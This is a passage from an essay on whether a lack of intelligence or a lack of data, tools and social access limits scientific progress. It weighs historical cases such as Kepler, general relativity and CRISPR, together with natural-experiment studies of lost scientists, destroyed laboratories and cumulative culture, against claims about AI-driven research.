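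The counts also leave out discoveries that nobody made even though the inputs were ready, as Amodei believes happened for years with CRISPR. This omission favours the critics, because a multiple is by definition within reach of at least two people, so lists of multiples overrepresent discoveries for which human ability was sufficient. If a smarter mind's main advantage were finding what others overlook, the discoveries that showed this advantage would be missing from the lists until a human made them, and usually afterwards too.

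## Case histories of famous discoveries

One way to judge what held up a discovery is to measure how long it came after the last necessary observation, tool or technique became available. A long gap suggests a shortage of insight or attention, because everything else was ready, while a short gap suggests that data or tools were the limit.

A few discoveries come up repeatedly in this debate, and the test gives very different results for them.

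| Discovery | Last necessary input | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptical orbits, 1605 | Tycho Brahe's measurements of Mars, which Kepler first saw in 1600 | 5 years |
| Kepler's third law, 1618 | Copernicus's figures for the planets' distances, 1543 | 75 years |
| General relativity, 1915 | The anomaly in Mercury's orbit, 1859 | 56 years |
| Stellar parallax, 1838 | A precise enough telescope, 1829 | 9 years |
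| Detection of the Higgs boson, 2012 | High-energy collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, 2010 | 2 years |
| CRISPR as a programmable DNA cutter, 2012 | The finding that the system needs a second RNA molecule, 2011 | 1 year |

Choosing the last necessary input takes judgment, and a different choice can turn a short gap into a long one.

### Kepler and Tycho Brahe's measurements

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus proposed that the planets move around the Sun in orbits built out of circles. In 1595 the German astronomer Johannes Kepler thought he had found why the orbits have the sizes they do. There were six known planets and five perfectly regular solids, such as the cube, and the solids seemed to fit between the planets' spheres. The mathematician Terence Tao tells the rest of the story in *Terence Tao*, a 2026 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. To test the idea, Kepler needed the records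 of Tycho Brahe, a Danish nobleman who had spent decades measuring the planets' positions with the naked eye. Tycho let him see only a little at a time, so Kepler eventually took the data and had to fight Tycho's heirs over it. His theory turned out to be wrong by about 10%.

Tao thinks Tycho deserves as much celebration as Kepler, because Tycho's measurements were ten times as precise as any before them. Kepler needed that precision to work out the orbit of Mars. His best model with a circular orbit disagreed with Tycho's observations by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. Older observations could be wrong by ten arcminutes, so they would not have ruled out the circle, but Tycho's were accurate to about two. Kepler gave up the circle, and by 1605 he had concluded that the orbit was an ellipse. A cleverer astronomer might have thought of ellipses sooner, but could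 not have known they were right without Tycho's measurements.

A faster mind could have saved most of the five years Kepler spent calculating, but not the time Tycho spent observing. The most useful measurements of Mars come when it is opposite the Sun in the sky, about once every 26 months. Tycho took about twenty years to record ten of these oppositions.

By Kepler's third law, the square of the time a planet takes to go round the Sun is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Anyone could have noticed this 75 years before Kepler did, because it takes only those two numbers for each planet, and both were in print by 1543. With Copernicus's distances, the law holds to within 1% for Venus, Mars and Jupiter, and to within 4% for Mercury and Saturn.

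But they would have had little reason to believe it. Tao told Patel that Kepler was quite lucky to get the right law from six data points. A later astronomer, Johann Bode, found a different pattern in the same distances. It fitted Uranus and the asteroid Ceres when astronomers discovered them, but it failed badly for Neptune, predicting that the planet would be 39 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, when it is actually 30 times as far. Both patterns were based on six numbers, and astronomers needed new planets and Newton's theory of gravity to tell which one was a law.

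### General relativity

Most of what Einstein needed for general relativity, his theory of gravity, was old, although the theory is the favourite example of people who think a great mind can do without new data. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported in 1859 that the slow rotation of Mercury's orbit was faster than Newton's theory allowed. Bernhard Riemann had described the geometry of curved spaces in 1854, and by 1901 Italian mathematicians had turned it into a practical method of calculation. Einstein published special relativity, his theory of space and time without gravity, in 1905, and the final equations of general relativity in November 1915.

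Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, explains in Patel's interview *Michael Nielsen* (2026) that Einstein began working towards general relativity because special relativity contradicted Newton's theory of gravity. In special relativity, no influence can travel faster than light, but in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance. Einstein saw the contradiction almost at once. He tried the simplest repairs first, and when they failed he went through several wrong and rather ugly versions before he reached the final one. No new observation had prompted the work, and as Patel remarks in another interview, *Grant Sanderson*, Einstein wasn't trying to explain why light bends.

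So thought was the scarce input, but Einstein also needed data. He started from what others had measured, such as that all objects fall at the same rate, and he checked his work against old observations. In 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated that an early version of general relativity explained only 18 of the 43 arcseconds by which Mercury's orbit strayed from Newtonian predictions each century. The final version explained all 43.

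Einstein's prediction about starlight shows how far theory could go without new data. In 1911 he calculated how much the Sun would bend starlight, but his figure was about half the correct one. German astronomers went to Crimea to test it during the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and Russia interned them. If they had succeeded, they would probably have proved him wrong. Before the 1919 eclipse he doubled the figure on theoretical grounds alone, and the observations agreed with the new one. This fits Yudkowsky's argument that Einstein already had enough evidence, and that eclipse helped to convince other people four years after the discovery.

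Even a smarter physicist would have struggled to find general relativity soon after 1859, partly because the evidence pointed elsewhere. Uranus had also strayed from its predicted path, and Le Verrier had explained this by proposing an unknown planet, which astronomers found in 1846 and named Neptune. He then proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but it doesn't exist. A very intelligent astronomer in 1860 would have expected to find Vulcan. Nielsen argues that nobody could tell in advance which anomaly needed a new planet and which needed a new theory, so scientists had to pursue both. General relativity also depended on special relativity, which grew out of James Clerk Maxwell's 1865 theory of light, so fifty years is a fairer estimate of the gap.

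Even then, greater intelligence may not have been what was missing. Henri Poincaré was one of the best mathematicians alive, and according to Nielsen he understood both of the principles from which Einstein derived special relativity. Yet in 1909 he still believed that moving objects shrink because some force squeezes them. Nielsen guesses that Poincaré knew too much to give up the old explanation. If so, adding people with different starting assumptions might have helped more than making the best thinker cleverer. Patel suggests a similar approach for AI, in which many systems each pursue a different starting bias for a long time.

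### The Earth's motion and the wait for parallax

Aristarchus of Samos proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun. Greek critics replied that the nearer stars should then seem to shift position over the year (an effect called parallax), and nobody could see this happen. Their reasoning was correct, but the stars are so far away that the shift is tiny. Friedrich Bessel first measured one reliably in 1838, using a special telescope that his observatory had received nine years earlier. The shift was about 0.3 arcseconds, some 400 times smaller than the errors in Tycho Brahe's observations. Even a very intelligent astronomer could not have detected it without such an instrument.

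But astronomers hadn't waited for it. In *The Knowledge Machine*, Strevens dates general agreement about the layout of the solar system to between 1600 and 1700. Patel considers this a clear case of science advancing before its decisive tests were done. Kelly is right that some questions need a slow experiment, but scientists can sometimes settle them well enough to keep working before anyone runs the experiment.

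Astronomers still needed evidence that the Earth moves. The telescope dates from 1608, and by 1610 Galileo had used it to see Venus go through a full set of phases like the Moon's, which was impossible in Ptolemy's ancient system. The phases didn't prove that the Earth moves, because Tycho's compromise, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, predicted the same phases. Nielsen finds Newton's later argument the most compelling, because one theory of gravity explained the planets, falling objects and the tides.

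Aristarchus's idea also needed a better understanding of motion, which required no telescope. Tao told Patel that people found a moving Earth absurd because they believed, with Aristotle, that objects naturally come to rest, and they wondered why everyone didn't fall over if the Earth moved. Galileo studied motion by rolling balls down slopes and timing them with water. The Greeks had balls, slopes and water clocks too, so the gap of about 1,900 years between Aristarchus and Galileo on this part of the problem is hard to blame on a lack of equipment.

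Even a very good critic would have had difficulty judging Copernicus's theory. Tao says it was much simpler than Ptolemy's but less accurate. Patel says in the Nielsen interview that it wasn't simpler either, because Copernicus insisted on steady circular motion and had to add more small circles than Ptolemy. Both can be right, since a moving Earth explains why planets sometimes appear to go backwards, however many circles the rest of the model needs. In 1543, someone who judged the two theories only by how well they fitted the data would have wrongly chosen Ptolemy's.

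### The Higgs boson

In 1964 Peter Higgs, and separately François Englert and Robert Brout, explained how certain particles could acquire mass. Physics World describes their two papers as a case of simultaneous discovery. The theory implied that an undiscovered particle existed but didn't predict its mass, so nobody knew how powerful a collider had to be to make one. In July 2012 two teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced that they had found it.

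The Higgs boson is the best case for Kelly's view. It was discovered 48 years after it was predicted, and little more than two years after the Large Hadron Collider began its high-energy collisions. Only about one collision in a few billion produces a Higgs boson, so the teams spent much of those two years collecting enough of them.

The search might have taken less than 48 years. CERN's previous collider closed in 2000 after ruling out masses up to 114 GeV (gigaelectronvolts), and the particle's mass turned out to be 125 GeV. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a partly built collider in Texas, designed to be nearly three times as powerful as the Large Hadron Collider was designed to be. If it had opened around 2000, as planned, physicists might have found the particle a decade sooner. Besides machines, physicists lacked money and political support, and a superintelligence that made colliders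 cheaper would have eased both of those shortages.

The 1964 papers also came after a short gap, but they built on other theorists' ideas from the previous few years, not on a new experiment. So a short gap suggests a shortage of data or tools only if the last thing to arrive was data or a tool.

### CRISPR and the missing 25 years

Amodei uses CRISPR to argue that biologists miss discoveries that are already within reach. He writes that this part of the bacterial immune system had been known since the 1980s, and that people took another 25 years to realise they could repurpose it to edit genes. But nobody in the 1980s knew it was an immune system. In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and his colleagues in Osaka were sequencing a gene in the bacterium *E. coli* when they noticed a short stretch of DNA nearby that repeated at regular intervals, but they couldn't say what it was for.

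Most of what made the repeats useful came out of later experiments.

| Year | Finding |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Three groups report that the DNA between the repeats often matches viruses and other invaders |
| 2007 | Bacteria become immune to a virus by storing pieces of its DNA between the repeats |
| 2008 | The bacteria copy the stored pieces into RNA guides, and the system attacks DNA |
| 2010 | The system cuts the invader's DNA at a predictable place |
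| 2011 | The version with the cutting protein Cas9 needs a second RNA molecule |
| 2012 | Researchers program Cas9 to cut DNA of their choice in a test tube |
| 2013 | Researchers use it to edit genes in human cells |

Nobody could have deduced these facts from the sequence published in 1987. The idea of repurposing the system didn't take long either. Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer showed in 2008 that it attacks DNA, and they pointed out in the same paper that cutting chosen DNA could be useful. From then on, the experiments took the most time.

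More of the delay before 2005 was avoidable. The Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica had worked on the repeats since the early 1990s. He compared about 4,500 of the sequences between the repeats with public databases, and only 88 matched anything known, so the data had only just become good enough. Several journals then rejected his paper, which took more than a year to appear. This supports Amodei's complaint that the scientific community often delays promising work by failing to back it.

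A biologist who suspected the truth in 1990 could have tested it without the databases, by taking a virus that attacked their own bacteria and reading its DNA with methods from the 1970s. The 2007 experiment on yoghurt bacteria would also have been possible years earlier. But someone had to suspect the truth first, and a repeated sequence with no known function could have meant many other things. Editing human genes also depended on a 1994 finding that cutting a mammalian cell's DNA makes it far more likely to accept a chosen change at that spot.

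So it seems plausible that a much better scientist could have reached gene editing by the mid-1990s, but not by the late 1980s. The six steps after 2005 took eight years, and even at an optimistic six months each they would have taken three. Amodei's weaker claim, that CRISPR could have come years earlier, looks right. The case also fits his picture of AI as a "virtual biologist" that chooses and directs experiments, because the delays came largely from experiments that nobody had thought worth doing. CRISPR is a poor example of connecting facts already in the literature.

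### Tools, and who invents them

Several writers have concluded that tools determine how fast science as a whole advances. Derek de Solla Price argued in his 1984 essay *Of Sealing Wax and String* that new instruments transform science more often than theories do, and that many come from craftsmen's tinkering. The physicist Freeman Dyson agreed. In *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions*, he counts about twenty revolutions in the past five hundred years that began with tools and six or seven that began with concepts. He blames the philosopher Thomas Kuhn for making people think otherwise, because Kuhn's famous book relied on the example of quantum mechanics. Dyson gives no rule for what counts as a revolution, so someone else could easily reach a different total.

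*Discovery tools* (2026), by Alexander Krauss of the Spanish National Research Council and the London School of Economics, covers all 533 discoveries that won Nobel Prizes between 1901 and 2022. In 149 cases (28%), the discovery was itself a method or instrument. Another 25% came from people who had invented the tool they used, and 47% from people who adopted somebody else's. Krauss also studied a larger set of 761 major discoveries and, according to AcademicJobs, found that every one depended on a new method or tool. He found that the gap between tool and discovery averaged 30 years in the 1800s, but that 51% of discoveries since 1975 came within four years of the tool.

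This large-scale version of the gap test seems to favour the critics, but the finding that every discovery needed a tool shows only that tools are essential. Krauss's definition of a method is also broad enough to include mathematics and statistics, which people develop mostly by thinking. An earlier paper, *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024), reports that 23% of major discoveries since 1900 involved no experiment, though only 6% involved no observation.

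The shrinking gap could be partly an illusion too. Modern research uses more tools, so the newest of them is likely to be recent even if it wasn't the decisive one. Suppose each tool is equally likely to be any age from 0 to 60 years. The newest of two tools will be 20 years old on average, and the newest of twenty will be about three. If researchers counted the newest tool as the one that made the discovery possible, the gap would shrink from 20 years to about three without any change in what limits science.

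An obvious reply is that people invent instruments by thinking, so more intelligence should ease a shortage of tools, as Amodei expects. Krauss provides some good evidence for this in a study of the ten tools that led to the most Nobel discoveries, including the electron microscope and the particle accelerator. One or two people developed each tool, and most cost less than $1,000 in today's money. Ernest Lawrence built his first working accelerator for about $25 in 1929. Kary Mullis needed little more than a test tube, some simple reagents and a source of heat to develop PCR, the standard method of copying DNA. The main ingredients of PCR existed by the late 1970s, but Mullis didn't have the idea until 1983.

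The invention of the telescope may have been delayed by about 150 years. *Homo methodologicus and the origin of science and civilisation* credits it to a Dutch lensmaker who had no scientific purpose in mind. Spectacle makers had been selling both kinds of lens he needed since the fifteenth century. Poor glass may explain some of the delay, but probably not all of it.

Krauss draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same ten tools. Their inventors ran into a practical defect in an existing tool and fixed it by experiment, seldom starting from abstract theory. Ernst Ruska, for example, had to keep refining his electron lenses until the microscope worked. The tools also depended on one another. Arne Tiselius invented electrophoresis, a way of separating molecules with an electric field, to get around the limits of the ultracentrifuge, which his supervisor had developed a few years earlier.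 The low costs are for first versions, and the successors of Lawrence's $25 accelerator cost billions.

Krauss also found that most of the inventors of the ten tools were relatively unknown and had made no major discovery before, and that three of them published the tool as part of a doctoral thesis. This suggests that more people could have invented such tools than Amodei implies when he claims that the same few people often make the big discoveries in biology. Krauss's evidence does support Amodei's claim that the best projects are often small and cheap.

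The two sides agree more about tools than one might expect. Amodei quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who ranked new techniques ahead of new discoveries and new ideas as sources of progress. A 2026 review in Nature, *Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools*, suggests that helping to design instruments might be AI's most important contribution to science. The sides disagree about how much of making a tool is thinking, and the histories of ten famous tools can't settle that question.

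### How far famous cases can take the argument

A single case can refute a universal claim. General relativity shows that a major discovery need not wait for new data, and the Higgs boson shows that even the best theorists can be unable to confirm a theory without the right machine. But famous cases can't show how often a lack of intelligence, data or equipment holds up science, because people choose such cases for their fame or because they suit an argument.

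Nielsen gave Patel an example of what the famous stories leave out. In the 1990s, physicists noticed that the Pioneer spacecraft weren't quite where they should have been. The accepted explanation is that the spacecraft gave off slightly more heat in one direction, which pushed them a little off course, and not that general relativity had failed. Nielsen says that nearly all such anomalies turn out to have ordinary explanations. Histories focus on exceptions like the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which general relativity explained, so they make brilliant thinking about anomalies look more productive than it usually is.

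Hindsight also makes the gap between when a discovery became possible and when it was made look longer. Natural selection seems so simple that the biologist Thomas Huxley called himself stupid for not having thought of it, and the Roman poet Lucretius had written something similar nineteen centuries earlier. But Patel found that Lucretius had imagined a single round of elimination in the distant past, not a continuing process. Evolution also needed a very old Earth, and the geologist Charles Lyell made the case for one only in the 1830s. Darwin had the idea by the end of that decade, so the gap is less than ten years if a historian counts from Lyell instead of Lucretius.

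A table of gaps is also biased in the other direction. Like the counts of multiples, it leaves out whatever people are still overlooking, and the longest gaps may be the ones that haven't ended yet.

Finally, the bottleneck may have changed since these discoveries, in which case a shortage of insight in 1915 is poor evidence of one today. Tao told Patel that he isn't sure coming up with hypotheses is still the bottleneck. Scientists used to have an idea and then collect data to test it, but now they often collect a huge dataset first and look for patterns in it. AI has made ideas even easier to produce, and Tao thinks checking them is now the harder part.

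## Natural experiments on scientists, laboratories and access to knowledge

Natural experiments such as wars, fires and sudden deaths can test directly for a bottleneck. They give better evidence than historians' guesses about what would have happened to a famous discovery if its discoverer had been less able or worse equipped. An air force with 100 planes and 40 pilots could lose ten planes without flying any less, but if it lost ten pilots it would fly a quarter less. Similarly, if research slows when scientists leave but not when laboratories burn, scientists were the scarce input.

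### Nazi dismissals and Allied bombs

Fabian Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, applied this test to university physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in Germany and Austria. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law under which universities dismissed Jewish scholars and political opponents. About 15% of scientists in these subjects lost their posts. Some departments lost nobody, while Göttingen, then one of the best places in the world for mathematics, lost more than half of its mathematicians. A decade later, Allied bombs destroyed some university buildings and missed others. The crews were rarely aiming at universities, so the damage to a physics department had little to do with the quality of its physicists.

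Waldinger followed the departments from 1926 to 1980, measuring their output by papers in leading journals and the citations to them. In the short run, losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings lowered it by 0.05. If output followed a bell curve, the first loss would take a department from the 50th percentile to the 42nd, and the second to the 48th. The bombed departments had recovered by the 1960s, but those that lost scientists were still behind in 1980, nearly half a century after the dismissals.

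Losing people did more harm than losing buildings, and the harm lasted much longer. But both losses hurt at first, so both inputs had been in use. The gap is also smaller once cost is considered. If labour takes two-thirds of research spending, as in the modern figures that Jones uses, a tenth of the staff costs about twice as much as a tenth of everything else. For the same money, losing people would then have done about twice as much harm in the short run, rather than four times as much.

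The long-run result is harder to interpret. Waldinger found that losing star scientists did by far the most damage, because stars attract other successful scientists. In a separate 2012 paper, he found no sign that the colleagues left behind became less productive, so the lasting decline seems to have come largely from weaker hiring afterwards. But a good physicist who turned down a job at Göttingen still did physics elsewhere, and so did many of the dismissed scientists, often in Britain or the United States. The departments therefore probably lost much more than science as a whole did, which is the study's chief weakness as evidence about scientific progress.

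When a professor was dismissed, the department also lost skills, contacts and a reputation, and Waldinger's data can't separate the effects of these losses from the loss of intelligence. The bombed departments recovered because somebody paid to rebuild them, with equipment that was mostly for sale. Their recovery is good evidence that the loss of ordinary laboratories needn't hold science back for long, but it is little evidence about a field that needs a new collider.

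### Equipment that money can't replace

In January 2002 a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz destroyed two laboratories that did cancer-related research. The university put the cost at $4 million, but one scientist's worst loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, collected 102 such disasters from 1980 to 2012, including fires, floods and attacks by activists. They compared 244 heads of damaged laboratories with 244 scientists elsewhere who had similar careers.

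After the disaster, the affected scientists published about 16% fewer papers than the comparison group, or 0.62 fewer a year, and they showed no sign of catching up 15 years later. Their output of papers in the top 5% by quality fell about twice as much as their output in the bottom half. Damage of less than $100,000 made almost no difference.

What the scientists lost explains why this result looks like the opposite of Waldinger's. Those who lost only equipment they could buy again recovered within about two years, much as the bombed departments eventually did. The lasting losses came from things the scientists had made themselves, such as instruments, animal models and collections of specimens. Baruffaldi and Gaessler add that a department can recover by hiring new people, even if the scientist whose laboratory burned down never recovers.

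The loss of self-made equipment complicates the arguments on both sides of the debate. The laboratory heads still had their intelligence, knowledge and reputation, but their output fell by a sixth. However, the equipment had taken years of skilled work to make, and a faster mind could presumably rebuild an instrument sooner. It could do less to speed up the replacement of living strains, which take generations to breed.

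Heads of older laboratories who lost specialised equipment were an exception. They tended to change topic, and they recovered. Perhaps some had stayed with a fading topic because they already owned the tools for it. The study's main weakness is that scientists with older laboratories may also have more money and better contacts, which could explain the recovery. Baruffaldi and Gaessler also excluded disasters that killed or injured people, so they can't compare the loss of equipment with the loss of a colleague.

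### When a star scientist dies

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied what happens to a leading scientist's collaborators after the scientist dies. They compared the co-authors of 112 eminent American life scientists who had died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57, with similar people whose eminent co-authors were still alive. The quality-adjusted output of the dead scientists' collaborators fell by 5 to 8% and stayed down. Each star had 47 collaborators on average, so a star's collaborators together lost about as much output as two to four of them would normally produce, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

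The fall was steeper for collaborators who worked on topics close to the star's, but no steeper for those whose star had been well connected at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The collaborators therefore seem to have lost a source of ideas more than a patron. According to MIT News, the decline took several years to appear, perhaps because they were still working through ideas they already had.

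This suggests that exceptional minds are scarce and hard to replace. A decade later, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found something that seems to contradict this. The title comes from the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that a new scientific truth wins when its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. This time the economists studied the deaths of 452 stars, not all of them sudden, and compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which the stars had been working with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who had not died.

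| Output measured | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Collaborators' papers on any topic (112 deaths) | 5–8% lower, adjusted for quality |
| Collaborators' papers in the star's subfields (452 deaths) | 20.7% fewer |
| Other scientists' papers in those subfields | 8.6% more |
| All papers in those subfields | 5.2% more, possibly by chance |
| The other scientists' papers on any topic | No clear change |

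The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The collaborators did publish less after the star's death, but they had written only about 11% of the papers in the star's subfields. Their output there fell by a fifth, which reduced the subfield's total by about 2%, while the increase among everyone else added nearly 8%.

Most of the new papers came from scientists who had barely worked in the subfield before. They tackled its main questions with newer ideas from elsewhere, seldom built on the star's work, and wrote a disproportionate number of highly cited papers. The stars hadn't been keeping them out directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH grant panel and only three had edited a journal. Outsiders apparently preferred not to challenge famous scientists in their own subfields.

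While the star was alive, then, these subfields were short of people willing to enter them, not of able people. This is a social bottleneck, which smarter scientists might not remove. The subfields probably weren't short of tools or data either, since the newcomers published good work with what was available. The study's chief weakness as evidence about the pace of science is that the newcomers published no more papers in total than before, so they must have neglected other topics, and nobody knows how much progress was lost there. The study also covers only the life sciences, where most laboratories are small. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to keep more control in fields that depend on expensive shared equipment.

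### Mathematical talent and country of birth

A star scientist's death removes ability, experience and fame at once. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) comes closer to isolating ability by measuring it before careers began. It traces all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils, between 1981 and 2000. Contestants attempt six problems for up to 42 points, and the average score was 16.

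Each extra point a contestant scored was associated with 2.6% more mathematical papers later in life and 4.3% more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted success better than points on the easy ones. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the world's top ten departments, though that figure rests on very few people because only about 0.2% of contestants won a Fields Medal. Still, the study is hard to reconcile with Chollet's claim that exceptional people don't achieve proportionally exceptional things, because even among the world's best young mathematicians, small differences in score were associated with large differences in achievement.

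Contestants born in low-income countries wrote about 29% fewer papers and received about 43% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score (differences of 34 and 56 log points). They were also 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics.

If each extra point meant 2.6% more papers, coming from a low-income country reduced output as much as scoring 13 points lower, and the result is the same for citations. This is a large effect, since the standard deviation of the scores was 11 points. Agarwal and Gaule calculate that the whole group would have written about 10% more papers if contestants from low- and middle-income countries had been as productive as those from rich ones.

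The comparison isn't a true experiment, because nobody assigned scores or countries at random. Contestants from poorer countries may have trained harder to reach the same score, or may have wanted better-paid careers. A high score might also help a career by itself, for example by getting someone into a better university, and Agarwal and Gaule say they can't test for this directly. Mathematics needs almost no equipment, so ability probably counts for more there than in cell biology.

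### Lost Einsteins

The Olympiad contestants had already overcome many obstacles, such as finding out that the contest exists. Rich countries have about 15% of the world's population but produced 64% of the gold medallists. In *Who becomes an inventor in America?* (2017), Bell, Chetty and colleagues studied a much wider population by linking patent and tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-average incomes.

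Differences in early test scores explained relatively little of this gap. Pupils who did well in mathematics at about age eight were much more likely than others to become inventors, but mainly if their parents were well off. Contact with inventors seems to matter a great deal. Children who grew up around inventors in a particular technology were more likely to patent in that technology, and girls were more likely to do so if the inventors around them were women. Better schools are unlikely to explain such a specific pattern.

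Women and people from poor families make up no larger a share of the most influential inventors than of inventors in general. If the obstacles they face stopped only weak inventors, their share of the most influential would be larger. Bell and colleagues conclude that America has many "lost Einsteins", who would have made important inventions if they had met inventors as children. The study's chief weakness is its measure of ability, because a test at age eight can't identify a future Einstein. It also relies on patents, which aren't the same as discoveries.

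Finland has a better measure of ability because its army tests conscripts' intelligence. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017), by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, linked these tests to data on patents and family income. Agarwal and Gaule describe the correlation between visuospatial intelligence and becoming an inventor as significant but relatively weak. The correlation remained when Aghion's team compared brothers close in age, who share most of their upbringing. Much of the apparent advantage of a rich family disappeared once they accounted for the parents' education and the son's score. They found that a high score raised the chance of inventing by more when the father's income was high. The army data cover mostly men, and the study again uses patents to measure invention.

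### Cut off from the frontier

Scientists also depend on each other's findings, and in 1914 many lost access to them. The First World War interrupted the exchange of journals between the two sides, and afterwards Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until the mid-1920s. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home.

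After 1914 the first group published less in the top journals, did less of the kind of work that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. Productivity fell twice as much among scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as among those who had relied on the top 3%. The number of papers fell most among the most prolific scientists.

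So able people with laboratories of their own did less when they couldn't read the best foreign work, which supports Chollet's view that much of a scientist's ability lies outside the brain. On the other hand, they were missing the thinking of a small number of exceptional people abroad. The main difficulty is that the war also killed some scientists and gave others military work. If this happened more often in fields that relied on foreign research, the estimate overstates the effect of the missing journals.

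### The burden of knowledge

Even with access to knowledge, people still have to learn it. Benjamin Jones's 2009 paper, *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can study for longer, which shortens their productive years, or they can specialise, in which case they need teams to solve problems that cross specialities. Jones found both responses among American inventors. Their age at first patent rose by roughly 0.6 years per decade, and they increasingly worked in narrower areas and larger teams.

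These trends are not a natural experiment, and they have other possible explanations. A crowded job market can lengthen training, and expensive equipment can make teams larger. The lost years also explain little of the fall in research productivity that Bloom and his co-authors measured. At 0.6 years per decade, a century adds six years of study, or 15% of a career from 25 to 65. The number of researchers needed to double the density of chips rose eighteenfold in a few decades. If the burden of knowledge is a major cause of that decline in productivity, most of the harm must come from narrow expertise and the difficulty of working in teams.

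AI doesn't have to share this burden, because one system can copy its knowledge to the next, as Yudkowsky pointed out to Chollet. A single system can also read the literature of every speciality without choosing between breadth and depth. If narrow expertise does most of the harm, this breadth could be a bigger advantage than saving years of study.

The argument is strong for written knowledge. But as Azoulay and colleagues note in the earlier of their two studies, techniques often remain partly unwritten long after their discovery, and scientists pass them on within close teams. A system that has read every paper on a delicate procedure may still be unable to explain why it works in only one laboratory. It would need to practise the procedure or learn from someone who has.

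### What differences among people can show

Ability and surroundings both affect how much people discover, and their effects seem to multiply. If talent doubles a scientist's output and a good university also doubles it, a talented scientist at a good university produces four times as much as someone with neither advantage. The Finnish result, in which a high score helped most in a well-off family, fits this pattern, as does the American one. The wartime result also fits, because the same percentage loss means more lost papers for a prolific scientist. The Olympiad study is weaker evidence because Agarwal and Gaule measured output in logarithms, which assumes that the effects multiply.

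Multiplication would encourage people who expect AI to transform research, because it has no ceiling, but these studies can't show that it continues beyond the human range. In the earlier example of a project with two equally important tasks, doubling the output of one raises the result by 41% under a geometric average, which multiplies the two, and by 33% under the harmonic average that Jones favours. It would be very hard to distinguish these using publication records, yet after a hundredfold rise the geometric result is about five times the harmonic one.

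The mathematicians at Göttingen and the Olympiad gold medallists were exceptional, but none of them thought a hundred times as fast as their colleagues, as the minds Kelly and Amodei disagree about would.

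## Laboratory and field studies of cumulative culture

In *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016), Michael Muthukrishna, a psychologist at the London School of Economics, and Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, compare a society to a brain in which each person is a neuron. They argue that an invention doesn't need a heroic genius, just as a thought doesn't need one particular neuron. They attribute new ideas to lucky accidents, combinations of old ideas and small improvements. In their view, how fast a society produces new ideas depends on how many people each person can learn from, how faithfully people copy, and how much their methods vary.

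Yong (2013) quotes Henrich in *United We Improve*: "For producing fancy tools and complexity, it's better to be social than smart." Muthukrishna makes the same claim about individual innovators in LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016). He thinks exposure to new ideas, rather than raw skill, sets someone like Steve Jobs apart.

Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) illustrates the claim with two imaginary tribes, the Geniuses and the Butterflies. Each Genius has a one-in-ten chance of making a certain invention in a lifetime, but only one friend to learn from. Each Butterfly has a one-in-a-thousand chance, but ten friends. A person has a 50% chance of learning the invention from any friend who knows it. In the long run, about 18% of the Geniuses know the invention, compared with 99.9% of the Butterflies.

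This shows how widely an invention spreads, but not how soon somebody makes it. In a tribe of 100 Geniuses, about ten would make the invention in the first generation, while a tribe of 100 Butterflies would wait about ten generations for its first inventor. The first discovery matters more in science, where anyone can read a published result.

### Stranded explorers

Henrich's best-known evidence concerns explorers who died in places where local people lived well. In 1860 Robert Burke and William Wills left Melbourne to cross Australia from south to north. On the way back, they and a third man, John King, ran out of food at Cooper Creek. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers later gathered and ground nardoo themselves, but they grew weaker however much they ate. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha's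 way of preparing it probably removed most of the danger. Burke and Wills died in the winter of 1861. King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived until rescuers came.

All 129 men of Sir John Franklin's last expedition died in the Canadian Arctic in the 1840s, in a region where Inuit hunted and raised families. Half a century later, Roald Amundsen spent nearly two years in the same area, learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and survived.

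Muthukrishna and Henrich take such failures as evidence that big brains achieve little without inherited know-how. The explorers couldn't reinvent in a few weeks what other people had worked out over many generations. But they were few, hungry and short of time, and the harm from nardoo took weeks to appear, so their failure is also an example of Kelly's slow experiments. The cases also compare people who had local knowledge with people who had none, so they provide little evidence of how much a better mind could add to knowledge it already has.

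Nobody in 1861 knew about vitamins. A modern biochemist who tested the flour could have warned Burke without meeting the Yandruwandha. The biochemist's knowledge is cultural too, but it includes general theories that apply to unfamiliar plants.

### A formula for losing and gaining skills

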